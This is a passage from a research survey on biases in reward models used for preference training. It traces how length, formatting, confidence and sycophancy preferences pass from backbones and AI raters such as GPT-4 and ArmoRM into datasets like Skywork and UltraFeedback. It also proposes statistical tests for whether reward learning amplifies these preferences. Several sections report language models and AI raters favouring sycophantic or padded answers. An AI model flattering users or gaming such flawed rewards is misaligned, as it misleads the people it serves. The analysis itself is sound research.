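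Backbones seem to affect how reward models respond to writing style, broadly defined. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models, and found that they slightly favoured answers from models in the same family as their own backbone. The effect held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Reward models may score familiar phrasing higher, and the same bias could affect labels from AI raters built on similar language models. The study did not isolate the effects of length, formatting or tone.

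### Biases from a backbone's earlier training

Agreement with the user is the cue with the most evidence from the backbones themselves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open language models after each stage of training. On a test of whether models validate users and accept their framing, the pretrained versions scored 41 to 53%. Training on example conversations raised the scores to 75 to 84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every pretrained model tested gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason was largely absent from pretrained models and appeared with later training.

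These measurements cover what language models write, and a model that often writes agreeable answers won't necessarily score them highly once it becomes a reward model. Still, the measurements show that a reward model can start from a network that already tends towards agreement, and that this tendency comes partly from pretraining and partly from later stages.

Developers have good reason to start from a model that has been through those later stages. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on the instruction-following version of Llama 8B averaged 72.8%, against 64.9% for those built on the purely pretrained version. But the instruction-following version has usually had preference training already. If raters in that earlier round favoured long answers, a new reward model could inherit the preference from the model it was built on. It would then favour length more strongly than its own labels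 do, and reward learning would appear to have amplified the bias, even though part of it came from the earlier raters' labels.

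## When the labels come from AI raters

Much of what researchers call human preference data contains few human choices. AI raters are far cheaper. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 for each comparison by GPT-4 and put the cost of a human comparison at $0.75. A reward model trained on an AI rater's labels may favour long answers more than people do only because the AI rater already favoured them that strongly, in which case reward learning has not added to the bias.

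### Who labelled the Skywork collection

Many public reward models were trained on the Skywork preference collection, including some that Christian and colleagues used to study values from pretraining. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled the collection from public datasets, and the first version had 81,973 pairs.

| Part | Pairs | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
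| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule applied to GPT-4's safety labels |

Language models wrote the prompts and answers in Magpie. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues then used the average of those two scores to decide which pairs to keep. They noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger models, suspected a bias in ArmoRM, and subtracted a little from the small model's scores. This adjustment affected which pairs they kept, but not which answer in a pair was preferred.

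The last row of the table differs from Liu and colleagues, who list the annotator of WildGuardMix as "Human". They used its training set, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that humans labelled only the test set. For the training set, language models wrote both compliant answers and refusals, and GPT-4 labelled which requests were harmful and which answers were refusals. People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82 to 95% of them, depending on the question. Liu and colleagues then ranked the refusal higher if the request was harmful and the compliant answer higher if it was harmless. They kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, so the earlier model's preferences helped select the training data for the later one.

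That leaves HelpSteer2 as the only part in which people judged the answers. It makes up about 9% of the collection in both versions. The second version leaves out about 5,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues removed because the prompts overlapped with a benchmark.

Papers sometimes describe such labels as human. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes the WildGuardMix training labels as human-annotated, and Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, refer to its preferred answers as human choices.

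### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, has no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs. To stop style from predicting quality, the researchers included strong and weak models from the same series, so that similar writing would appear in both good and bad answers. They still warn that AI raters may favour certain lengths and styles.

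As a check, three students judged 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It matched their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, because ties were allowed. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences well. But an AI rater can match people on most pairs and still rely more heavily than they do on length or formatting in the rest.

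A reward model trained only on GPT-4's labels can also predict people's choices fairly well. Cui and colleagues trained one on UltraFeedback alone, and it correctly predicted 65.1% of the human choices in WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on WebGPT's own human labels, reached 61.5%, although it was smaller and the test pairs differed. Accuracy on human choices therefore doesn't show whether a reward model learned its preferences from people.

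### People and AI raters on the same pairs

Saito and colleagues made an early comparison of how people and AI raters respond to length. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge conversations from hh-rlhf, which already had human labels. The AI raters usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured verbosity bias as the difference between two rates of disagreement:

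$$P(\text{AI disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{AI disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The measure can be positive even when an AI rater favours length no more than people do. For example, it would be 0.2 if a person and an AI rater each picked the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. But 0.328 is hard to explain that way. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and GPT-4 disagreed with a fifth of those choices, it must have disagreed with about 53% of their other choices. It would then have picked the longer answer in about 69% of all pairs.

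*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for Chinese, offers a more careful comparison. Its 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 comparisons of three answers a day, or roughly 12 minutes per comparison, and could look facts up. GPT-4o judged answers to the same prompts and was told to ignore length. Both favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to favour the shorter one when the difference was large. GPT-4o also tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while people showed no clear preference for position. Wen and colleagues describe all these tendencies as not very pronounced.

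The gap is wider in the same project's training data, where preferred answers were on average 16% longer than rejected ones in the part that GPT-4o labelled and 2% longer in the part that people labelled. The two parts differ greatly in size and may differ in their prompts, so some of the gap may not come from the raters. A reward model trained on the human part predicted people's choices on new open-source prompts 85.2% of the time. One trained on the GPT-4o part did so 77.8% of the time, despite having almost nine times as many comparisons. The test favoured the model trained on human labels, because the same team of annotators labelled both its training data and the test.

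Length bias is easier to see in pairs of answers that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined such pairs using spoken versions of Chatbot Arena answers, and every AI rater tested leaned significantly towards the longer answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI raters on written answers. Most favoured longer ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was a truncated copy of it, so Claude Sonnet 4 was not simply choosing the shorter answer.

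For formatting, the best comparison uses MultiPref, where GPT-4-turbo judged the same pairs as the experts and crowdworkers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits each set of labels rewarded. All three broadly rewarded the same traits, such as structured formatting, but the experts' labels did so least strongly and GPT-4-turbo's most strongly. *Feedback Forensics* suggests the AI rater may follow simpler rules than people do.

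The shortcut view would predict that order for the two human groups. But inconsistent labeling could produce the same pattern, because random choices weaken any preference in the labels, and MultiPref's experts often disagreed.

AI raters and people differ most on agreement with the user. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, three AI raters preferred the more sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people split roughly evenly. None of these comparisons isolates a confident tone, so it is still unclear whether AI raters favour confidence more than people do.

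### One set of principles, three AI raters

The Gemma example in *From Constitutions to Control* showed that written principles discouraging sycophancy don't reliably keep it out of a reward. The same study repeated the procedure with two other AI raters, and the results differed.

The researchers first turned the principles for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of answers on these behaviours, then ranked the same answers under the principles. The reward is a weighted sum,

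$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k$ is the answer's score for behaviour k and $w_k$ is the weight that best predicts the rankings. To score sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance changed, the original answer counted as sycophantic.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three models used the same principles, so the principles can't explain the difference. The AI raters' own preferences might explain it, but each model also scored the answers it ranked, so the difference could come from how well each model recognised sycophancy.

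A positive weight on sycophancy also describes only its effect with the other 88 scores held fixed. Gemma could have ranked sycophantic answers lower overall, for example because they were less accurate, and the weight could still be positive. Because the weight is visible, a developer can reverse it or constrain its sign, which is much harder in an ordinary reward model.

### How a preference passes from model to model

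An AI rater's preferences can also reach a reward model indirectly, through the labels of another reward model. GPT-4 labelled part of the Skywork collection directly, and it influenced the much larger Magpie part through its ratings of the answers in UltraFeedback. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used those ratings to build ArmoRM, which predicts 19 kinds of rating and combines them into one score. UltraFeedback supplied 240,000 of the roughly 585,000 examples for predicting ratings, while HelpSteer, which 200 people rated, supplied 35,000. ArmoRM then chose the preferred answers in Magpie, and Skywork's reward models learned from those choices.

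GPT-4's ratings also reached ArmoRM through its backbone, an earlier reward model from the project described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). That project's training data included UltraFeedback too. In the version of the data listed in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, UltraFeedback is more than twice as large as any other source.

A bias can weaken along the way. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings ArmoRM predicted were highly correlated with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each:

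$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each λ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with predicted verbosity on UltraFeedback. This probably removed much of the preference for length before ArmoRM labelled anything for Skywork. The adjustment was not designed to remove a preference for lists or a confident tone, and the correlation with verbosity may not be zero on Magpie's answers. Liu and colleagues also included OffsetBias in the collection because its rejected answers look good but contain errors, which should discourage a reward model from relying on appearance.

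A bias can also grow even if every reward model reproduces its labels faithfully. Suppose ArmoRM's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the amount of formatting in an answer, and both follow a bell curve. If ArmoRM labelled random pairs, the more heavily formatted answer would win about 56% of the time. But Magpie pairs the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring, which would raise that to about 63%. The score difference corresponding to these win rates rises from 0.26 to 0.53, so a reward model trained on Magpie's pairs could favour formatting twice as strongly as one trained on random pairs.

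These figures are only illustrative, and no published study seems to have traced a single cue through every step from GPT-4 to a Skywork reward model. Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned to choose longer answers from human preference data in which longer answers tended to win. If they are right, the length bias began with human raters and GPT-4 passed it on, perhaps in a stronger form.

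In the runs by Christian and colleagues, training on the Skywork collection narrowed the gap in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models but didn't close it. ArmoRM, which produced most of the labels in those runs, was itself built on Llama 3, so those labels may have carried some of Llama's values. The runs therefore didn't test how well human choices can override a backbone.

### Why agreement between models says little about people

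Let h, l and r be the log-odds with which people, the training labels and the reward model favour a cue. The gap between the reward model and people then has two parts:

$$r - h = (l - h) + (r - l)$$

The first part is the difference between the labels and people's preferences, and the second is amplification. Suppose people split evenly between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one, an AI rater picks the sycophantic answer 80% of the time, and the reward model copies the AI rater exactly. Then h is 0 and l and r are both 1.39, so amplification is zero and the whole difference between the reward model and people comes from the AI rater. Someone who believed that people had supplied the labels would wrongly attribute that difference to reward learning.

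In this example, the AI rater and the reward model favour sycophancy equally, and would do so whatever people preferred. Their agreement shows that the reward model learned its labels. It would be evidence about people only if we had separate reason to think the AI rater shares their preferences on that cue, and the comparisons above suggest that it often favours the cue more strongly than people do. A developer who uses GPT-4 to check a reward model trained on UltraFeedback has the same problem, because GPT-4 supplied the labels.

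Agreement among several reward models is not much better evidence if they share training data. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels in a popular mixture of about 700,000 pairs that includes UltraFeedback. Reward models from different developers can therefore share a bias learned from the same AI rater. The three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested for sycophancy avoid this particular problem because all three learned from human comparisons.

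## Do reward models lean on cues more than their labels do?

The copy view predicts that a trained reward model will favour a cue such as length as strongly as its training labels do, while the exaggeration view predicts that it will favour the cue more strongly. Several studies seem to have made this comparison and found that reward models favour surface cues far more than people do. But most of them used percentages or correlations, which can both suggest amplification even when a model has copied its labels perfectly.

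### A faithful copy can pick the longer answer every time

Suppose again that raters prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that matches this preference exactly scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. If a test records only which answer scores higher, the model picks the longer one in 100% of such pairs. Comparing that 100% with the raters' 60% would wrongly suggest that the model had greatly exaggerated their preference.

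Researchers often ask three people to judge each pair and take the majority verdict, which narrows the gap only slightly. If the three judge independently, all three choose the longer answer in 21.6% of pairs and exactly two do in 43.2%. The longer answer therefore wins the vote in about 65% of pairs, while the faithful copy still picks it in every pair.

Real pairs differ in quality as well as length, so a reward model that faithfully copies people's preferences won't always pick the longer answer. But it picks whichever answer it scores higher, however narrow the lead, while people's votes on close pairs split both ways. The percentage of pairs in which it picks the longer answer will therefore usually be further from 50% than the percentage of people's votes for the longer answer, on the same side.

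### A correlation can rise while the reward for length stays the same

Correlations mislead in another way. Suppose a reward model's score is

$$r = 0.4\,L + 1.0\,Q$$

where L is an answer's length and Q its quality, each with a standard deviation of 1 and uncorrelated with the other. The correlation between score and length is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1.0^2}} \approx 0.37$$

A second model gives the same reward for length but has learned only a quarter of the quality signal, so its weight on Q is 0.25. Its scores have a correlation of 0.85 with length, more than double the first model's, even though both models reward an extra paragraph equally. The correlation is higher because quality contributes much less to the second model's scores.

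The correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT could arise this way if the model gave length a weight of 0.4 and had learned about two-fifths of the quality signal. *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations between length and reward of about 0.27 to 0.47 for recent reward models. The models at the upper end may reward length more, or they may respond less to everything else.

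A reward model that misses most of the quality signal is still a bad guide for policy training, because its rankings depend mainly on length. But the problem is that it fails to detect quality, since its weight on length isn't inflated.

### People and reward models on the same rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between people and reward models. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each cue, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to add the cue and then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions in each counterfactual pair were therefore rewrites, so any traces of rewriting were less likely to favour one version.

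Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the cues, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required knowledge of language-processing research. The last column of the table shows how often a reward model's pick differed from the majority verdict.

| Cue | Reward models picked the version with more of it | People picked it | Models and people disagreed |
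|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | a little less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same cues in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between the amount of each cue and the choices made averaged +0.36 over the five cues for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that ordinary training turns subtle patterns in the data into stronger and misplaced preferences.

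The rise in preference for structure from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the models doesn't show that the models lean on structure more than the labels do. A model that faithfully copied a 65.5% preference would pick the structured version in every pair that was otherwise equal. People who saw the same rewritten pairs chose structure as often as the models did.

Length is harder to explain away, because the models and the people leaned in opposite directions, and counting wins normally exaggerates a preference without reversing it. But it can appear to reverse one if, for example, 52% of people prefer the longer version in six pairs out of ten and only 13% do in the other four. A reward model that copied these preferences faithfully would pick the longer version in the first six pairs, or 60% of the time, while majorities of three people would favour it only 34% of the time. These rates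 are almost exactly what Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

The human judges' low rate of agreement counts against this explanation. In the example, all three judges would agree on about 40% of pairs, because they would nearly always agree where the preference was strong. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that their judges were unanimous on only 14 (about 16%) of the 89 length pairs that produced a majority. Most people's preference for the shorter version was evidently weak, but the majority chose it in 59 pairs and the longer version in 30, a split that is unlikely to be chance. The difference in direction between models and people therefore looks real.

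People and models both picked the plainer version more often than the one with jargon, but the models were closer to 50%. If the models had copied these people faithfully, counting wins should have moved them further from 50%. Their 47.5% rate of choosing jargon is also about what a model that ignored jargon would produce. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with the 49% expected if the two groups had chosen independently at the same rates. So the models seem to lack people's dislike of jargon rather than to prefer it. They also chose jargon less often than it was preferred in their training labels, though the answers in the training pairs differed in many other ways.

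For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the agreeable version slightly less than people did. The prompts asked for opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the result is weak evidence about agreement with factual mistakes. Still, it means reward learning does not exaggerate every cue, which is not visible in the average correlations. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe a correlation of +0.36 as nearly three times as predictive as one of −0.12, but a ratio between correlations of opposite sign has no clear meaning.

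Comparing these models with people also doesn't show whether they rely on length more than their labels do, because they learned from the Skywork collection, where AI systems produced most of the labels. If those labels favoured longer responses, the models may have learned the preference from them.

One clue suggests that this did not happen. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, and people leaned towards the shorter versions. The labels apparently did not favour length overall, so the models' preference for it came from somewhere else. The clue is not conclusive, because GPT-4o was told to make answers longer and change nothing else, which mostly adds padding, whereas longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information. A model that had learned to reward information might reward padding as if it were information.

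### Natural answers, sorted by who won

Tests on naturally occurring answers avoid the oddities that rewriting introduces. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Gemma2-9B, on the same 30,000 pairs from hh-rlhf. In the test data, raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Both models predicted the raters' choices much better when raters had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one.

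A faithful copy of the raters' preferences would also show that difference, so the difference on its own isn't evidence of an exaggerated preference. Suppose the log-odds that raters choose the longer answer follow a bell curve across pairs, with an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters would then choose the longer answer 58% of the time. A faithful copy picks the answer that raters are more likely to choose in each pair, and the first row shows the results.

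| Reward model | Correct when raters chose the longer answer | Correct when raters chose the shorter answer | Ranked the longer answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy (illustration) | 79% | 54% | 65% |
| Built on Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 57% | 65% |
| Built on Gemma2-9B | 81% | 48% | 69% |

The last column for the two real models is calculated from their accuracies and the 58% figure, so it is approximate. The Qwen-based model behaves almost exactly like the faithful copy. The Gemma-based model ranks the longer answer first somewhat more often and does worse when raters chose the shorter one. It may favour length too strongly, or it may have learned less about quality, which would fit its lower overall accuracy (66% against 70%). The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, but it gives the faithful copy an overall accuracy of 69%, close to the Qwen-based model's 70%.

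Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve that predicts reward from length alone. Predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A single number for length bias would therefore understate the bias for short answers and overstate it for long ones. A policy that already writes 300-token answers would gain little reward by making them longer.

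We can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the model relies on length more than its labels do. Very short answers are often poor, and the curve doesn't control for quality. People's preferences may follow a similar curve, since Wen and colleagues found that people tended to choose the shorter answer when the difference in length was large. But their data show preference by the difference in length between two answers, while the curve shows reward by absolute length, so the two aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would fit curves to the hh-rlhf labels and the reward model's scores in the same way.

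### Pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built a test set, Arena-StyleConflict, using only votes for the shorter of two answers. They took 1,000 pairs of English answers from a public collection of 140,000 Arena votes and left the text unedited. In each pair, the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the one the voter preferred and had at least as much formatting.

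Five public reward models agreed with the voters on 33% of these pairs on average, ranging from 20% for a Mistral-based model to 51% for InternLM2-7B-Reward. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models seem to greatly overvalue length and formatting.

The selection makes this figure hard to interpret. If voters chose the longer answer 60% of the time in every pair, a faithful copy would always pick the longer one and score 0% on a test set made only of votes for shorter answers. More realistic assumptions give less extreme results. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which an AI rater told to prefer length matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena votes. With a preference of that size and a bell curve like the one above, a faithful copy would agree with 56% of the votes for shorter answers if the curve's standard deviation were 1, and 37% if it were 0.5.

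Arena-StyleConflict also leaves out pairs of similar length, and voters may favour length more strongly in the remaining pairs. If they chose the longer answer 65% of the time, the faithful copy's agreement would fall to about 16% with the smaller standard deviation. An average of 33% is therefore compatible with faithful copying.

The differences between the five models are more informative, because all of them were tested on the same pairs. At most one of the scores can match what a faithful copy of these voters would get, so most of the models must depart from the voters. Some may favour length too strongly, while others may be poor at recognising what made the shorter answer better. The models were also trained on labels from other people or from AI raters, and those labels may have favoured length more than Arena's voters do.

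The test would be more useful if it also included the pairs in which voters chose the longer answer. A model that merely fails to detect quality should do badly on both sets once its preference for length is taken into account, whereas one that detects quality but gives too much weight to length should do badly where voters chose the shorter answer and unusually well where they chose the longer one.

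### Confidence scores that the labels rarely contain

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied a cue that is nearly absent from training data. They added a line stating the writer's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, to paired answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In one test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was labelled the worse of its pair in RewardBench.

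Because the two copies were otherwise identical, even a tiny preference for high confidence could have decided every comparison. Another of their tests shows that the preference was large enough to outweigh some differences in quality. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

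According to Leng and colleagues, training sets for reward models generally contain neither prompts that ask for a confidence score nor answers that state one. The models therefore had almost no preferences about these scores to copy or amplify, and must have extended something they had learned elsewhere. If raters prefer a confident tone, a model could extend that preference to high confidence scores. The bias could also come from the backbone, because a high number after a piece of work often means a good mark.

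The preference could also be a sensible guess. If a reader can't tell whether an answer is right, a stated confidence of 9 is some reason to trust it. This justification is weaker for answers the benchmark counts as worse, because the models could usually tell them from the better ones when no scores were attached. Low confidence would be more honest for a wrong answer. Leng and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so it is unknown whether raters would have chosen differently.

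### A sound test of amplification

A sound test would estimate how much one unit of a cue changes the log-odds of winning, both in the labels and in the reward model's choices on the same pairs. The pairs should be new to the model, because it might have memorised the choices in its training data, and the labels should come from the same source as the training labels. The analysis should also include the best available measure of quality, because the weight on length is hard to interpret alone. The table shows why with the earlier example, in which the labels give length a weight of 0.4 and quality a weight of 1.0.

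| Reward model | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Overconfident about everything | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| Amplifies length | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Misses most of the quality | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The overconfident model has the highest correlation, but it does not amplify length relative to other features. It doubles every score, including the part due to length, so it ranks every pair of answers exactly as the faithful copy does. Best-of-N selection would return the same answers with either model. In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the developer can undo it by doubling that penalty. Adjusting the penalty would not correct the model that amplifies length alone.

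Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, offer a way to measure how much labels lean on a cue, which is half of the test. For each rater, they estimate how much a chosen feature adds to the log-odds that the rater picks an answer. They apply this method to MultiPref, which records who made each judgement, and count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer.

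They also prove that one can learn from the votes how raters' biases differ, but not what bias all raters share. If every rater's bias towards length rose by some amount and the true value of length fell by the same amount, the predicted votes would stay the same, so votes alone can't show whether a shared preference for length is a mistake. Researchers can test for amplification without settling that question, because a reward model that copied the votes faithfully would reproduce the total effect of length, whatever mixture of bias and real value produced it.

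The two halves of the test also need the same statistical treatment. A reward model's score difference is a log-odds, and comparing the average score difference directly with the raters' win rate would make a model that copied the raters faithfully appear to exaggerate their preferences. In the illustration for hh-rlhf, the log-odds averaged 0.38, but a win rate of 58% corresponds to only 0.32, because the average of many probabilities lies closer to 50% than the typical pair's probability does. A simple remedy is to convert each score difference into a probability, draw a simulated choice with that probability, and fit the same regression to the simulated choices and the real ones.

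None of the studies in this section made that comparison, which would need more judgements than most of them collected. Three people judging each of 100 pairs would measure a preference of 0.41 to within about 0.23 at best. That is precise enough to detect a reward model that has doubled the preference in its labels, but not one that has increased it by a quarter.

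## Are longer answers preferred because they are better?

Even a perfect measurement of how strongly labels favour length would not show why raters chose the longer answers. They may prefer length itself, or the longer answers may be better. In the experiment that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, the AI rater told to prefer length also matched 57.7% of the human choices in PRISM, but either explanation could produce that figure.

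### How length and quality become entangled

A raw correlation between length and preference mixes several possible causes. Raters may like length itself or use it as a shortcut for judging quality. They may also prefer longer answers because those answers are better, since extra length can make room for a warning or a worked step. The writer's ability affects both length and quality, because a stronger language model tends to write more and to write better. Finally, the prompt affects length, quality and the rater's choice, because some questions call for long answers.

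Even when one model writes all the answers, the longer ones may be preferred because their content is better. Saito and colleagues had the language model Vicuna write 100 answers to each of three prompts, and GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer ones. They acknowledge that the longer answers may actually have been more helpful.

People's preference for longer answers also has limits, and quality alone could explain the patterns found in two studies. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues scored longer answers higher until repetition became a problem. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of answers in many languages, both people and AI raters slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suggest this may be because very long answers contained gibberish.

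The raw figure can be very misleading, as some invented counts show. Suppose one set of 1,000 pairs comes from thorough writers, whose longer answers are usually better, and another from rambling writers, whose longer answers are usually worse. The table shows how often raters chose the longer answer.

| Writers | Pairs where the longer answer is better | Pairs where the shorter answer is better | All pairs |
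|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 600 of 800 (75%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Rambling | 180 of 200 (90%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

With thorough writers, the longer answer wins 65% of the time, but raters show no preference for length once we hold quality fixed, because the better answer wins 75% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. With rambling writers, raters do favour length, although they seem indifferent to it until we account for quality. The better answer wins 90% of the time when it is longer and only 60% when it is shorter. If the effects of length and quality add up in log-odds, these raters would choose the longer of two equally good answers about 71% of the time.

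How a study defines a better answer can determine whether longer answers seem to be preferred for their quality. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 choices between AI answers to clinical questions from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers. Surface features explained slightly more of the choices than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. However, the surface features included clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and completeness matters in medicine because leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient. The researchers also fitted each group of features separately, so if length and accuracy could both explain the same choices, those choices count towards both groups.

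### Information as the reason for preferring length

Hu and colleagues count the amount of information in an answer as part of its quality. They assume that a rater's opinion of an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that the rater accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, and it generally grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure H by conditional entropy, reasoning that repeating a text adds no information. If they are right, raters prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information.

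Their main tests used GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them against its own default answers. One test pasted each answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information. The repeated answers won less than half the time, so GPT-4 did not reward length as such. But this repetition is such an obvious defect that the result is weak evidence about subtler padding.

In most of their other data, length and information rose together. When GPT-4 wrote answers to fit different word limits, the answers' average length rose from 146 to 913 words and their entropy by about a quarter. GPT-4 preferred these answers to its default ones 21% of the time at the shortest length, 71% at around 700 words and 67% at the longest. A rater who wanted information would produce these results, but so would one who liked length up to a point. The same problem affects their test of ten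 public reward models, all of which scored detailed answers highest on average and concise ones lowest.

The human study described earlier is more useful here because its 25 participants also compared answers with references of similar length. GPT-4 wrote each reference to fit the same 200-word range as its paired answer. The table shows how often people preferred GPT-4's answers when it had followed each instruction.

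| Instruction to GPT-4 | Against its default answers | Against references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

In each row, matching the answers' length brought the win rate about halfway back to 50%. So roughly half of the advantage or disadvantage was associated with length, including any extra information in the longer answers.

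That figure is approximate because the references differed from the default answers in content as well as length. GPT-4 had to change the content to meet the word limits. The length ranges were also wide, so a 40-word answer would be compared with references averaging 146 words. When Llama 3 70B wrote the concise answers, matching for length raised their win rate only from 5.7% to 7.2%. Either the lengths were poorly matched or those answers lost mostly for other reasons, such as Llama being a weaker writer than GPT-4.

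### Lawyers and the reversed length order

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested people more directly in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by asking for different degrees of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers who compared answers from different levels chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers might have been judging quality, length or both.

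Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again with the length order reversed. The excellent answer stayed the same, and Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one to a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent answer and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker answer. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons. Against the longer versions they won 43.7%.

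To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 63% of the time. Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage, or 65% if calculated in log-odds. With only 12 lawyers, though, the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

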